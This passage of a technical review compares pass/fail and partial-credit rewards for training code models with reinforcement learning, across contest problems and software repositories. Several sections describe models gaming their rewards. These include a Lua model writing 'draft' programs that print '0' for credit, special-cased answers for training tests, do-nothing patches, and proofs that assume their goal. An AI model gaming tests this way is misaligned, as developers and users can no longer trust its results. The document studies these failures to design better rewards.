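| *Agnostics* | 2025 | 1 for passing all tests | Models abused a partial reward | Yes, with an extra 0.2 for wrong programs that ran without error |
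| NousCoder-14B | Undated | +1 for passing all tests, otherwise −1 | Problems have verifiable answers | No, only training algorithms |
| X-Coder | 2026 | Pass rate | — | — |
| *SecureCodeRL* | 2026 | Up to 0.6 for valid code that runs and prints, plus 0.4 × pass rate | Reduce crashes and missing output | — |
| *RefineRL* | 2026 | Squared share of tests passed before the first failure | Give later tests more weight than easy early ones | Yes, with pass/fail and an unsquared version |

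### What a successful recipe can show

DeepCoder and NousCoder produced good models with pass/fail rewards, so these rewards can work, but that does not show that a pass-rate reward would have failed on the same problems. PRIME, CURE and X-Coder give reason to doubt that partial credit always ruins training.

Pass/fail rewards were also workable because the starting models were already capable. DeepCoder's could solve about half of LiveCodeBench, and NousCoder's could reliably solve a large share of its training problems. A much weaker model trained on the same problems would produce many more groups in which every program fails.

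Comparing final scores across recipes reveals little about which reward works better. DeepCoder and NousCoder both used pass/fail rewards on the same training problems, yet NousCoder finished about seven points higher on LiveCodeBench. NousCoder started from a newer model that already scored nearly eight points higher, and the two teams used different versions of the benchmark. A similar gap between a pass/fail recipe and a pass-rate recipe could also come from differences other than the reward.

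These scores also measure programming skill, not how much a model gamed its training tests. LiveCodeBench uses problems outside the training set, where answers hard-coded for the training tests are useless. A model could have special-cased a few hundred training problems and still have learned enough from the others to score well.

Selection probably also affects which recipes get published. A team whose model starts printing NO is likely to change the reward and publish the version that worked. Published recipes would then make every reward look safer than it is, and would mention failures mainly in a line explaining the final choice.

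*Agnostics* describes in some detail how partial credit failed. Its main reward is 1 for passing every test. In a separate experiment on Codeforces problems in Lua, a small Qwen model could also earn 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The average reward from these wrong answers rose faster than the average reward from full solutions. In the outputs the researchers inspected, the model often announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem. The resulting models also scored lower on two sets of Lua problems, especially on the held-out Codeforces problems.

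Unlike DeepCoder's precaution, this is direct evidence of gaming, but the measured loss of skill is harder to interpret. The paper calls the comparison model Qwen3-4B-CF-Fortran, which suggests it was trained in Fortran instead of Lua. If the name is right, the two models differed in more than the reward. The experiment also tested a different kind of partial credit from the one that worried DeepCoder's developers. A program that printed "0" received 0.2 without passing any tests, whereas a pass-rate reward would have given it credit only for tests where 0 was the right answer.

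## Controlled comparisons on programming-contest problems

At least three teams have each trained two copies of a model on contest problems, one with a pass/fail reward and one with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. In each comparison, the final scores differ by about two percentage points or less. Two teams found that pass/fail did as well or slightly better, and one found that the pass rate did better after a short run.

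### Final scores

Li and colleagues published the most detailed comparison. They trained on 3,521 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode and tested on 403 newer ones. They started from Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 ("R1-distilled 7B" below). Each run lasted 768 steps. At every step the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, so each training problem came up about 14 times. The runs in each pair differed only in the reward.

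| Starting model | Algorithm | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| R1-distilled 7B | RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With one attempt per problem, the two rewards score within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four pairs. Gaps that small mean little, and in the RLOO pair, for instance, training on the pass rate scored one point higher on LiveCodeBench and one point lower on LeetCode. The exception is Qwen3-4B, which scored lower with the pass rate on both sets, by 1.2 and 3.0 points.

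With 16 attempts, pass/fail leads in all four pairs, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Supporters of partial credit would expect the reverse, since its extra signal on hard problems should help the model solve more of them. One possible explanation, which Li and colleagues did not test, is that rewarding the pass rate on these problems pushes the model toward whichever wrong program scores best, so it tries fewer of the rarer approaches that would occasionally succeed. Pass/fail does not change the mix of attempts until one of them works.

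The gap is also only seven to nine problems. When Li and colleagues compared the two GRPO runs of the R1-distilled model problem by problem, 15 test problems were solved only by the run trained on pass/fail reward and 8 only by the run trained on the pass rate. If each of those 23 problems were decided by a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. A lead in all four pairs is harder to attribute to chance, but the pairs share the same test problems, and they report no repeat runs with different random seeds. They also kept the learning rate and other settings fixed instead of tuning them for each reward.

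On the training problems, the same two runs agree 97% of the time, with both solving 2,650 problems and both failing on 774. This agreement is less decisive than it sounds because both runs began with the same model, and the problems it could already solve would mostly count as agreement whatever the reward did. The failures are more informative. The pass/fail and partial-credit runs each failed on a little over 800 problems, and each solved only about 50 of the problems the other failed.

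### Faster learning at the start

The pass rate's one clear advantage was that the R1-distilled model learned faster with it early in GRPO training, before the pass/fail run caught up. This early lead was much weaker under RLOO.

Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation accounts for the difference. Suppose eight of 16 programs pass 40% of the tests and the other eight pass 50%. The standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO gives the better eight an advantage of +1. RLOO, which skips the division, gives them about +0.05. If instead one program passed every test and the other 15 passed none, that program would get +3.87 under GRPO and +1 under RLOO. The small difference between failing programs therefore gets about a quarter of the weight of a lone full pass under GRPO, and about a nineteenth under RLOO.

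An early lead may also explain the one result in favour of partial credit. In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company Kuaishou. After 100 steps, the model solved 61.0% of LiveCodeBench problems when trained on the pass rate and 59.2% when trained on pass/fail. They chose the pass rate for their released model, arguing that treating a program as entirely wrong when it fails only on corner cases discards useful information.

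A comparison that stops after 100 steps may end while the pass-rate reward is still ahead. But the two teams used different models, data and training algorithms, so the length of the run is only one possible explanation. The tests could matter too. The Klear-Reasoner recipe drops problems with fewer than 16 tests and uses DeepSeek-R1's success rate to screen out problems whose tests look faulty. A pass rate from a larger and cleaner suite should better indicate how close a program is to working.

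Su and colleagues also point out that the average reward was higher and steadier with partial credit. The higher average isn't evidence of better programs, because a program's pass rate is never lower than its pass/fail reward. Switching to partial credit would raise the average even if the model kept writing the same code.

### Discarded programs and longer answers

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, lists partial credit among the approaches that did not work. Mistral's usual pass/fail reward gives a program 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.9 if it passes all of 20 randomly chosen tests, which are the same for every program in the group. In a 250-step comparison on a 24-billion-parameter model, a reward proportional to the share of tests passed led to a 2% lower score on LiveCodeBench than the usual reward.

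In another *Magistral* experiment, reinforcement learning on code problems raised a 24-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score from 22.7% to 42.7%, while training on mathematics alone raised it to 38.3%. Mathematics training therefore achieved more than three-quarters of the gain without any code reward, which leaves limited room for the choice between two code rewards to affect the score.

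Partial credit made training faster. Mistral drops every group whose programs all earn the same reward, and the pass-rate run discarded a third as much data as the pass/fail run. It therefore needed to generate fewer programs to complete 250 steps. For example, if pass/fail had discarded 60% of groups and the pass rate 20%, filling a batch with 100 usable groups would have taken 250 groups under pass/fail, twice the 125 needed under the pass rate.

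Li and colleagues instead had their model write the same number of programs at each step under both rewards, and groups without a signal stayed in the batch. With pass/fail, the model therefore had fewer useful groups to learn from, but it still finished level or slightly ahead. Together, the two experiments suggest that pass/fail's final scores don't depend on extra computing to replace the wasted groups. A team that can only do a short run might still prefer the pass rate, because it wastes fewer groups early in training.

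Mistral also found that the model's answers lengthened more slowly with partial credit. A reasoning model's answer is mostly the working it writes before the final program, and Mistral regards longer answers as the main source of improvement during training. To check this, Mistral made many slightly altered copies of a trained model and measured their rewards and answer lengths. The average reward rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

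Slower growth in length could therefore have contributed to the lower score, or it could be only a symptom of slower learning. Partial credit could plausibly slow this growth because a quick, incomplete program already gets some reward, which leaves less to gain from working on the problem for longer. Mistral instead suggests that partial rewards may give "false signal to incorrect solutions" and react more to minor differences between programs. It did not test either idea.

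### Where the updates point

Li and colleagues also investigated why a denser reward brought no lasting gain. Their training data ruled out one possible explanation, that programs usually passed all the tests for a problem or none of them, which would have made the pass rate equivalent to pass/fail. Excluding groups in which every program earned the same reward, 47.2% of rewards lay between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of groups contained at least three different values.

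That left the direction of the updates. Li and colleagues took a copy of the R1-distilled model from early in its pass-rate run and collected groups in which no program passed every test. These are the groups where partial credit is supposed to help. They kept 392 problems for which the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 could write a fully passing program, then ran the following probe on each:

1. Record the log-probability that the model assigns to DeepSeek-R1's correct program.
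2. Apply one small GRPO update, using the model's own 16 failing programs and their pass-rate advantages.
3. Record the log-probability of the correct program again.

The quantity of interest is

change = log π_after(correct program) − log π_before(correct program)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the program. A positive change means that learning from the failures made the correct program more likely. Across the 392 problems, the changes clustered close to zero. So the pass rate produced updates, but on average they did little to move the model toward the correct program.

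For comparison, Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct program to each group and gave it a reward of 1. The correct program's probability then clearly rose under both rewards. This is a generous benchmark, because the model was learning from a close paraphrase of that same program.

A more serious limit of the probe is that a contest problem has many correct programs, and an update could make some of them more likely without affecting the one DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The result is also hard to reconcile with the faster early learning, since the copy of the model came from that same early period. Li and colleagues don't resolve this, but the early gains may have come from groups that did contain a full pass, or from general habits such as reading the input properly, which help with every problem but barely change the probability of one particular solution.

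When the probe was repeated with one failing program at a time on a random sample of 20 problems, many groups contained some programs whose updates made the correct solution more likely and others whose updates made it less likely. The totals were small because these effects largely cancelled out.

### Helpful and harmful failures

To find out which kinds of programs had opposing effects, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failing program with the correct one and classify its main fault. They called a program helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic, overfitted to the tests, or was too slow.

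Of the 392 problems, 318 had both harmful and helpful failing programs. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In the other 202, the best helpful program passed at least as many. The pass rate therefore gives some indication, though a noisy one, of which failures are worth building on.

In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. Training would then make the harmful program more likely and the helpful one less likely.

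One of their examples is the brute-force program mentioned earlier, which passes 84% of the tests. The task is to compute, for each cell in a grid of whole numbers, the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12345. The program multiplies all the cells into one integer, then divides it by each cell in turn. This gives the right answers on small grids, but on large ones the integer has so many digits that the program runs out of time.

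A small patch won't make the program fast. Taking the remainder after each multiplication keeps the numbers short but breaks the division. In a grid that contains only 5 and 2,469, the full product is 12,345, which leaves a remainder of 0. Dividing that by 5 gives 0, but the correct answer for the cell containing 5 is 2,469. A fast program has to avoid division, for example by storing the product of everything before each cell and the product of everything after it.

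The other program in the example contains a logical error and passes fewer tests, but Li and colleagues consider it a better starting point for a correct solution. Using the pass rate as the reward makes the model more likely to write the brute-force program and less likely to write this one.

The time limit probably makes such cases more common. Li and colleagues set it at three times the official solution's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds. If the official solution finishes in a tenth of a second, a brute-force program can take a hundred times as long and still get credit for the test.

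### How far to trust the labels

These counts depend on the judgement of a language model, DeepSeek-R1, and its labels are open to dispute because it compared each failed program with a single correct one. A program with a different but sound algorithm and one small bug could count as harmful. So could the slow program from the two-number problem, which only needs a list replaced with a set to fix it.

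Li and colleagues checked how much the results depended on the judge. DeepSeek-R1, the original judge, was given each program's pass rate, which might have influenced its verdict. Hiding the pass rate reduced the share of problems with opposing advantages from 57.4% to about 42%. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to call a program harmful only on strong evidence reduced the share to about 22%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share was between 21.5% and 26.6% under all four versions of the instructions.

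So 57.4% is at the high end of a wide range. Even the lower figures should be read with some care, because a problem counts if it has a single opposing pair among 16 programs. A reward that ranked programs correctly most of the time would still produce some of these problems.

The other result held up better. Among problems with both kinds of failure, the best harmful program outscored the best helpful one in 28.8% to 37.4% of cases, across all the judges and instructions used. But GPT-5.4 found both kinds of failure in only about 200 of the 392 problems, so these reversals fell from about 30% of all problems to between 16% and 19%.

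This diagnosis fits the pass@1 scores better than the pass@16 scores. A pass/fail reward produces no update on a group with no full pass. If the pass-rate reward's updates on the same groups mostly cancel out, the two runs should score about the same, as they did with one attempt per problem. The pass-rate reward did worse with 16 attempts, but its updates would have to be harmful on balance to explain that, and the probe found changes near zero.

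### Partial credit by input size

A plain pass rate misranks programs partly because it gives credit for constant answers such as NO. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested a form of partial credit that gives such answers much less. The researchers sorted each problem's tests by input length. A program earned one-sixth of the reward for passing every test with an input of up to 100 characters, two-sixths for passing every test up to 1,000 characters, and so on up to 1 million. It earned the full reward only for passing every test.

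In the two-number problem, a program that always prints NO would earn nothing if the answer to one of the shortest tests is YES. The slow program would earn credit for every input size it could handle in time. This ranks the two programs much more sensibly than a plain pass rate does.

Zheng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest in any of these comparisons, and found that the graded reward rose more smoothly but did not improve the final share of problems solved. A continuous version, based on the size of the smallest input that a program failed on, performed slightly worse. Both versions deny easy credit to most constant answers, so such answers can't be the whole reason partial credit fails to help.

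Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that the graded reward contains nothing new, because it is exactly the average of six pass/fail rewards. Five of them ignore tests above a certain size, and the sixth counts every test. Likewise, a plain pass rate is the average of many pass/fail rewards with one test each. Averaging changes how much each outcome counts, but the model still doesn't learn why its program failed.

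They illustrate this with a simplified form of training that penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. The best policy is then

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where y is a program, π₀(y) is its starting probability, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula also shows how partial credit narrows the gap between correct and incorrect programs. Compare a correct program with one that always prints NO and passes 65% of the tests. With β at 0.1, a pass/fail reward multiplies the odds in favour of the correct program by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A pass-rate reward multiplies them by e³·⁵, or about 33. Zheng and colleagues trained without the penalty, as did Li and colleagues, so the formula is a guide to the incentives and not a prediction of either team's results.

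Zheng and colleagues tested whether the missing information mattered by having the model try again after seeing its failed program and a summary of the test results, such as whether the program had timed out or given wrong answers. They did not reveal the hidden inputs. The model reached 62.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.2% when it got the same number of extra attempts without that information. The benefit was smaller and less consistent in their other experiments, so they treat the result as exploratory.

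*CodeScaler* (2026) also reports a small advantage for pass/fail, but it uses test results to train a separate model that judges programs, and uses that model's scores as the reward. Training the judge on pass/fail labels gave an average of 42.88% over four benchmarks, compared with 42.41% for pass rates. The pass-rate version scored lower on all four, by less than a point each time.

Li and colleagues tried two other forms of partial credit on contest problems: giving harder tests more weight, and switching from the pass rate to pass/fail a third of the way through training. Neither consistently beat pass/fail.

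All these models are small by current standards, and a stronger model would leave fewer groups without a full pass unless it trained on harder problems. Contest problems are also short and self-contained. On software repositories, Xu and colleagues found that performance collapsed quickly with a plain pass-rate reward, a far larger effect than any in these comparisons.

### Gaming in these runs

None of these comparisons measures how often the model gamed its tests. Li and colleagues come closest, with a label for programs that rely on a heuristic or overfit to the tests, but their total for harmful programs also includes slow programs and ones that use a different algorithm. A reward that led to more special-casing could therefore have the same total as one that led to more brute force.

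Zheng and colleagues count how often models write programs that work on small inputs but are too slow for large ones, which they call reward hacking. They trained separate models with pass/fail rewards that each ignored tests above a different size. When the reward included fewer large tests, the model's programs ran out of time or memory more often on the full suite. Stricter rewards reduced those failures but led to more wrong answers on hard problems, so the share solved barely changed. The graded reward showed the same trade-off. Slow programs are often honest attempts, so this count does not measure cheating.

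The figures from Li and colleagues allow a rough check for special-casing. Programs with hard-coded answers would count as solutions on the training problems, where the same tests set the reward, but not on the held-out problems. If one reward had led to far more special-casing, the model trained with it should do unusually well on the training problems compared with the held-out ones.

No such difference appears. Both GRPO runs of the R1-distilled model solved between 76% and 77% of the training problems. On the test problems, the pass/fail run solved about 57% and the pass-rate run about 56%. Much of this drop of around 20 points would occur without special-casing, because a model does better on problems it has practised and the test problems may also be harder. The similar drops make it unlikely that special-casing was widespread under only one of the rewards. This comparison could not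 detect a few dozen special-cased problems, or special-casing that was equally common under both rewards.

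## Controlled comparisons on software repositories

Li and colleagues found that using the pass rate as the reward on contest problems sped up early learning but did not raise the final score. The choice between pass/fail and partial credit matters more on software repositories, because the agent starts with a working project and most of the tests check that it still works.

The standard reward is again pass/fail. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), for example, an agent's patch (its code changes) earns 1 if it passes all tests of the requested change (fail-to-pass tests) and of existing behaviour (pass-to-pass tests), and 0 otherwise.

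### The do-nothing patch

If a task has 95 pass-to-pass tests and 5 fail-to-pass tests, an agent that submits the repository unchanged passes the first 95 and gets a pass-rate reward of 0.95. The table shows this empty patch in a group with three others.

| Patch | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests broken | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.95 | +0.57 |
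| Broad fix | 4 of 5 | 6 | 0.93 | +0.34 |
| Narrow fix | 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.97 | +0.80 |
| Faulty edit | 0 of 5 | 20 | 0.75 | −1.71 |

No patch passes all the tests, so a pass/fail reward gives no training signal. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed makes the model more likely to do nothing, and favours doing nothing over a patch that does most of the requested work.

Under partial credit, an edit can gain at most 0.05 over doing nothing but can lose up to 0.95. The harm comes from this imbalance, not from the high score for doing nothing, because the 75 old tests that all four patches pass cancel out of every advantage. Suppose an agent solves the task completely with probability p, and otherwise fixes nothing and breaks ten tests. Its average score is p + 0.85 × (1 − p), which exceeds the 0.95 for doing nothing only if p is above two-thirds. Under pass/fail, trying is worthwhile at any p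 above zero.

*Socratic-SWE* (2026) scores the two kinds of test separately. Its reward is the sum of a bonus for a full pass, a weighted share of the fail-to-pass tests passed and a weighted share of the pass-to-pass tests passed. An unchanged repository still gets the full pass-to-pass term. But if the two shares have equal weight, the broad fix scores well above the unchanged repository, because it gains 0.8 on the fail-to-pass share and loses only 0.06 on the pass-to-pass share.

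Xu and colleagues describe a case from aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, in which a fix that was one line short of complete had a lower pass rate than the original code. The original code passed 65 of 66 tests (0.985). An agent added the right check but forgot to import a name that the check used, and the resulting error reduced the number of passing tests to 63. With one more line, all 66 passed.

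### What happened in training

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open 30-billion-parameter model, on 4,455 issues from Python repositories, with eight attempts per issue at each step. They ran the same set-up with several rewards, including pass/fail, the plain pass rate and their own method, CodeLift.

A rule set in advance stopped any run whose validation score stayed below the untrained model's for 30 consecutive steps. "Collapse" here means meeting that condition. The plain pass-rate run met it and was last evaluated at step 50 of a planned 200. Whether the run would have recovered is unknown, and each method was trained only once.

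They blame three imbalances in the pass rate. Duplicated tests count the same behaviour several times, and easy tests outnumber hard ones. Both of these also occur on contest problems. The third is specific to repositories. On most issues, pass-to-pass tests greatly outnumber fail-to-pass tests, so avoiding breaking existing behaviour counts for more than making progress on the issue.

To measure the imbalance between the two kinds of test, the researchers scored one set of patches under both the pass rate and CodeLift. Under the pass rate, the average penalty for a patch that broke more than it fixed was 3.71 times the average reward for one that fixed more than it broke. At that ratio, an edit that either helps or harms has to help about 79% of the time to be worth making. Under CodeLift the ratio was 1.08, lowering the threshold to about 52%. The patches came from the CodeLift run, so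 the 3.71 ratio was measured on a healthy model's patches, not on the collapsing model's.

In the last three batches of the collapsing run, 58.3% of the total positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. At the same stage of the CodeLift run, 81.6% went to patches that raised it. The patches that left the pass rate unchanged were not necessarily empty, because an agent could also get that result by editing code that no test covers, or by fixing one test and breaking another.

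Two further runs help to separate the causes. In one, Xu and colleagues replaced the pass rate with the harmonic mean of the two kinds of test:

reward = 2fp / (f + p)

where f is the share of fail-to-pass tests passed and p the share of pass-to-pass tests passed. An unchanged repository has f = 0 and earns nothing. This corrects only the imbalance between the two kinds of test, and the run did not collapse. In the other, they kept a single pass rate but gave hard tests up to three times the weight of easy ones. That run did collapse. Tripling the weight is too little to remove the incentive: in the example above, with triple weight on all five fail-to-pass tests, doing nothing would still earn 95/110, or 0.86. With one run of each, this is suggestive evidence that the large number of pass-to-pass tests caused the collapse.

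### How CodeLift weights the tests

CodeLift has no list of which tests check the same behaviour, so it infers this from the results. For each issue it takes these steps:

1. Run every test on all eight final patches.
2. Group tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches.
3. Group patches that have identical test results.
4. For each group of tests, count the groups of patches that fail it, and divide by the sum of these counts to get a weight.
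5. Reward each patch with the total weight of the test groups it passes.

Here is the calculation for the four patches above, assuming the broad fix passes both new tests that the narrow fix passes, and the faulty edit breaks the same six old tests as the broad fix, plus 14 more.

| Tests | Patches that fail them | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 75 old tests | None | 0 |
| 14 old tests | Faulty edit | 0.08 |
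| 6 old tests | Faulty edit, broad fix | 0.17 |
| 2 new tests | Faulty edit, unchanged | 0.17 |
| 2 new tests | Faulty edit, unchanged, narrow fix | 0.25 |
| 1 new test | All four | 0.33 |

The five new tests now carry three-quarters of the weight instead of a twentieth. Leaving the repository unchanged earns 0.25, below the group's average of 0.29, so training makes the model less likely to do it. The weights also change as the model improves, and a test's weight drops to zero once every patch passes it.

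The broad fix now ranks first with 0.50, ahead of the narrow fix with 0.42, although it breaks six tests and the narrow fix breaks none. CodeLift counts those six tests as one group because they failed together. This is reasonable if they all check one feature but understates the damage if they check six, and it is hard to tell which is true from only eight patches.

An issue in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, shows the method on real patches. Three tests checked for a new deprecation warning, one checked the module's list of public names, and one checked that an existing function still worked. Four others passed on every patch. Patch A added the warnings but left the list wrong and broke the function. Patch B corrected the list and kept the function working but did not add the warnings. Neither patch is finished. A has the higher pass rate, by seven tests to six, because three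 tests checked the same behaviour. CodeLift scores B higher, by 0.625 to 0.375.

### Credit for work in progress

The second part of CodeLift concerns the order of events within an attempt. Agents often run tests of their own while they work. At those points CodeLift saves a snapshot of the repository and later scores it with the same hidden tests and weights. Each stretch of work then gets its own advantage:

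advantage = score at the end of the stretch − average final score of the other patches

In one attempt on the numerical library NumPy, the agent first fixed a pattern for reading version numbers and passed all eight tests. It then rewrote the pattern and broke five of them. Both edits get an advantage of −0.52 when credit is based only on the final patch, whereas with snapshots the first edit gets +0.14 and the rewrite gets −0.52.

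CodeLift uses the results of the agent's own tests only to determine when to take a snapshot. The results never enter the reward, so an agent gains nothing directly by writing easy tests.

### Results

Xu and colleagues evaluated the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues from Python projects, and on 266 Python issues from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each model made eight attempts per issue. "Adapted VeRPO" is VeRPO's weighting as they adapted it for repositories.

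| Training reward | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@8 | Pro, pass@1 | Pro, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.00% | 50.60% | 12.17% | 35.71% |
| Pass/fail | 34.63% | 56.80% | 16.54% | 41.73% |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45% | 58.00% | 16.92% | 38.72% |
| Harmonic mean with snapshots | 35.55% | 58.40% | 19.36% | 42.48% |
| Adapted VeRPO | 34.45% | 55.40% | 19.50% | 42.86% |
| CodeLift without snapshots | 35.83% | – | 19.88% | – |
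| CodeLift | 38.30% | 62.80% | 20.16% | 43.23% |

On Verified, removing the incentive to do nothing lets partial credit match pass/fail but not beat it, as in the contest results. On Pro, adapted VeRPO and both versions of CodeLift beat pass/fail by about three points or more with one attempt. This is the best evidence here that well-designed partial credit can train a better programmer. With CodeLift, 75.1% of groups produced a signal, compared with 47.9% with pass/fail.

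In the CodeLift ablation, the new weighting adds 1.20 points over pass/fail on Verified, and snapshots add another 2.47. On Pro, the weighting adds 3.34 points and snapshots only 0.28. Two-thirds of the gain on Verified therefore comes from snapshots, which assign credit within an attempt, a separate problem from how to score the finished patch.

The 2.47-point snapshot effect is puzzlingly large given how rarely CodeLift seems to split attempts. It splits an attempt only where the hidden test results change between snapshots, and Xu and colleagues report 1,047 intermediate stretches over 210 batches, or about one per hundred attempts if each batch held its full 512. Such rare corrections could still matter, but some of the effect may be due to chance.

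Xu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 2.10 to 5.28 points for CodeLift's lead over pass/fail on Verified. The interval covers variation between issues but not between training runs. Variation between runs could be large, since the pass/fail model's validation score moved between 30.4% and 35.0% in the last stretch of training. CodeLift's score stayed between 35.8% and 36.2%, so it led throughout that stretch, but the size of its lead depends on when training stops.

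They repeated the comparison between pass/fail and CodeLift with a stronger coding model and a different set of issues. CodeLift again scored higher, by 2.2 or 4.4 points on Verified with four attempts, depending on the algorithm. They did not repeat the plain pass-rate run, so the evidence for the collapse comes from one run of one model.

### A small experiment with the opposite result

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) report that rewarding an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for the share of tests passed raised its score on repository tasks from 4% to 22%, while a pass/fail reward raised it only to 4.2%. They conclude that fine-grained rewards are essential for complex tasks.

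The scarcity of successful attempts explains the pass/fail result. Training used groups of four attempts, and if a model solves 4% of its tasks, about 85% of such groups contain no success and provide no training signal. With only 90 training tasks, very little signal remains.

The 22% is harder to interpret. They evaluated on 25 tasks and described the scores as "test suite passing ratios" in their set-up section, but later called them success rates. If the scores are ratios, the experiment shows that training on the share of tests passed raises the share of tests passed, which is a much weaker finding. They also don't explain how they treated pass-to-pass tests. The starting score of 4% suggests that these tests contributed little to the score, because an unchanged repository would normally pass far more than 4% of its tests. Their reward may therefore have lacked the flaw that Xu and colleagues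 blame for the collapse.

### Partial credit with a penalty for any regression

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, defend partial credit in a different form. At the data company Surge AI, they trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. Their reward is

R = G × (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

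where F₁ to Fₙ are the results of the n checks on the requested behaviour, and G is 1 if every pass-to-pass test passes and 0 otherwise. A patch that meets 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25. One that meets all 12 but fails one of 100 pass-to-pass tests earns 0. The command-line tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so there the reward is simply the share of checks met.

Mehta and colleagues emphasise that G leaves "no exchange rate" between new and existing behaviour, so an agent can't make up for damage by adding features. G also removes the reason to do nothing. An unchanged repository earns 0, the lowest possible reward, so an agent that tries and breaks something is no worse off than one that never tried.

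| Patch | Pass/fail | Pass rate | CodeLift without snapshots | Mehta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Broad fix | 0 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Narrow fix | 0 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Faulty edit | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The drawback is that the broad fix now earns the same reward as the faulty edit. If every patch in a group breaks something, the group provides no training signal, no matter how much of the requested work each patch does.

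They make the usual argument for partial credit, that on hard tasks many groups contain no full pass and so give no signal under pass/fail. Partial credit can still rank the patches in such a group if some of them preserve existing behaviour. The contest experiments showed that a ranking is of little use if it often favours the wrong programs, so the argument depends on how the patches fail.

Mehta and colleagues report that, before training, their model failed 83 of 113 tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the failed attempts broke no existing test. These failures are mostly near-misses, where partial credit should work best. A weaker model that breaks existing tests more often would lose more of its signal to G.

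Their reward still counts every check equally, so the duplication problem remains. In a DeepSWE task with 20 requirements, the untrained model missed one requirement and failed 16 of 137 tests as a result, so 5% of the requirements accounted for about 12% of the score.

Training raised the model's score from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. But Mehta and colleagues trained with only one reward, so the gains show that this form of partial credit can work on a very large model, not that it beats pass/fail. They also report that the model learned to meet every stated requirement, which they link to losing reward for each one it missed. A pass/fail reward might have taught the same behavior, since missing any requirement would forfeit the whole reward.

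### Whether doing nothing is gaming

A model that leaves the repository unchanged earns a reward of 0.95 without doing the task, which fits the definition of reward hacking in *Coding or Cheating?*. But this behavior differs from special-casing and harness tampering in ways that affect how to address it.

In the unchanged repository, 95 behaviours work and 5 don't, so the test results are accurate. An agent that submits an empty patch hasn't deceived anyone or exploited a gap in the suite. Better tests usually expose special-casing, but here each additional regression test raises the reward for doing nothing. Empty patches are also easy to detect by measuring the share of issues solved, whereas a special-cased patch can be mistaken for a solution.

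For these reasons, the do-nothing patch is better described as the result of a poor incentive than as gaming. The formula is at fault because it gives credit for work that the project's developers did before the agent arrived. The collapse Xu and colleagues saw is therefore evidence about which reward trains a better programmer, but it is weak evidence about which one leads to more cheating, which they did not measure. They cut off network access and removed the repositories' version history in every run so that no model could look up the real fix.

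Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, treat inaction and cheating as separate problems. For repository patches, the reward is the share of new tests gained minus the share of existing tests broken, plus a bonus for a full solution, so an unchanged repository scores zero. When agents write programs with formal proofs, an agent that never submits scores −1.5, because agents might otherwise stop submitting once they learn that most attempts score near zero. An agent that gets a proof accepted by assuming what it had to prove scores −2 or less.

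## Gaming observed in training under each reward

The training comparisons so far measured how well models program but not how often they cheat. In a smaller group of studies, researchers looked for cheating by reading the programs their models wrote or by building tasks in which they could always tell a real solution from a fake one. Only one of these studies tried both rewards in the same environment.

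### Credit for code that runs

The Lua experiment in *Agnostics* is still the clearest account of a model gaming partial credit. Wrong programs earned an extra 0.2 if they ran without an error, and the model began writing "draft" programs that printed "0". An empty program could also earn the 0.2.

Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem with probability p, crashes or times out with probability c, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong answer. It earns p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c) on average, while printing "0" always earns 0.2. Printing "0" is therefore the better policy whenever p is less than a quarter of c. Crashes are common when a model writes the language poorly. A model that solves 5% of its problems and crashes on 40% would average 0.16 with honest attempts, compared with 0.20 for printing "0" every time.

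The researchers trained two models with the extra 0.2 and compared them with one trained on pass/fail:

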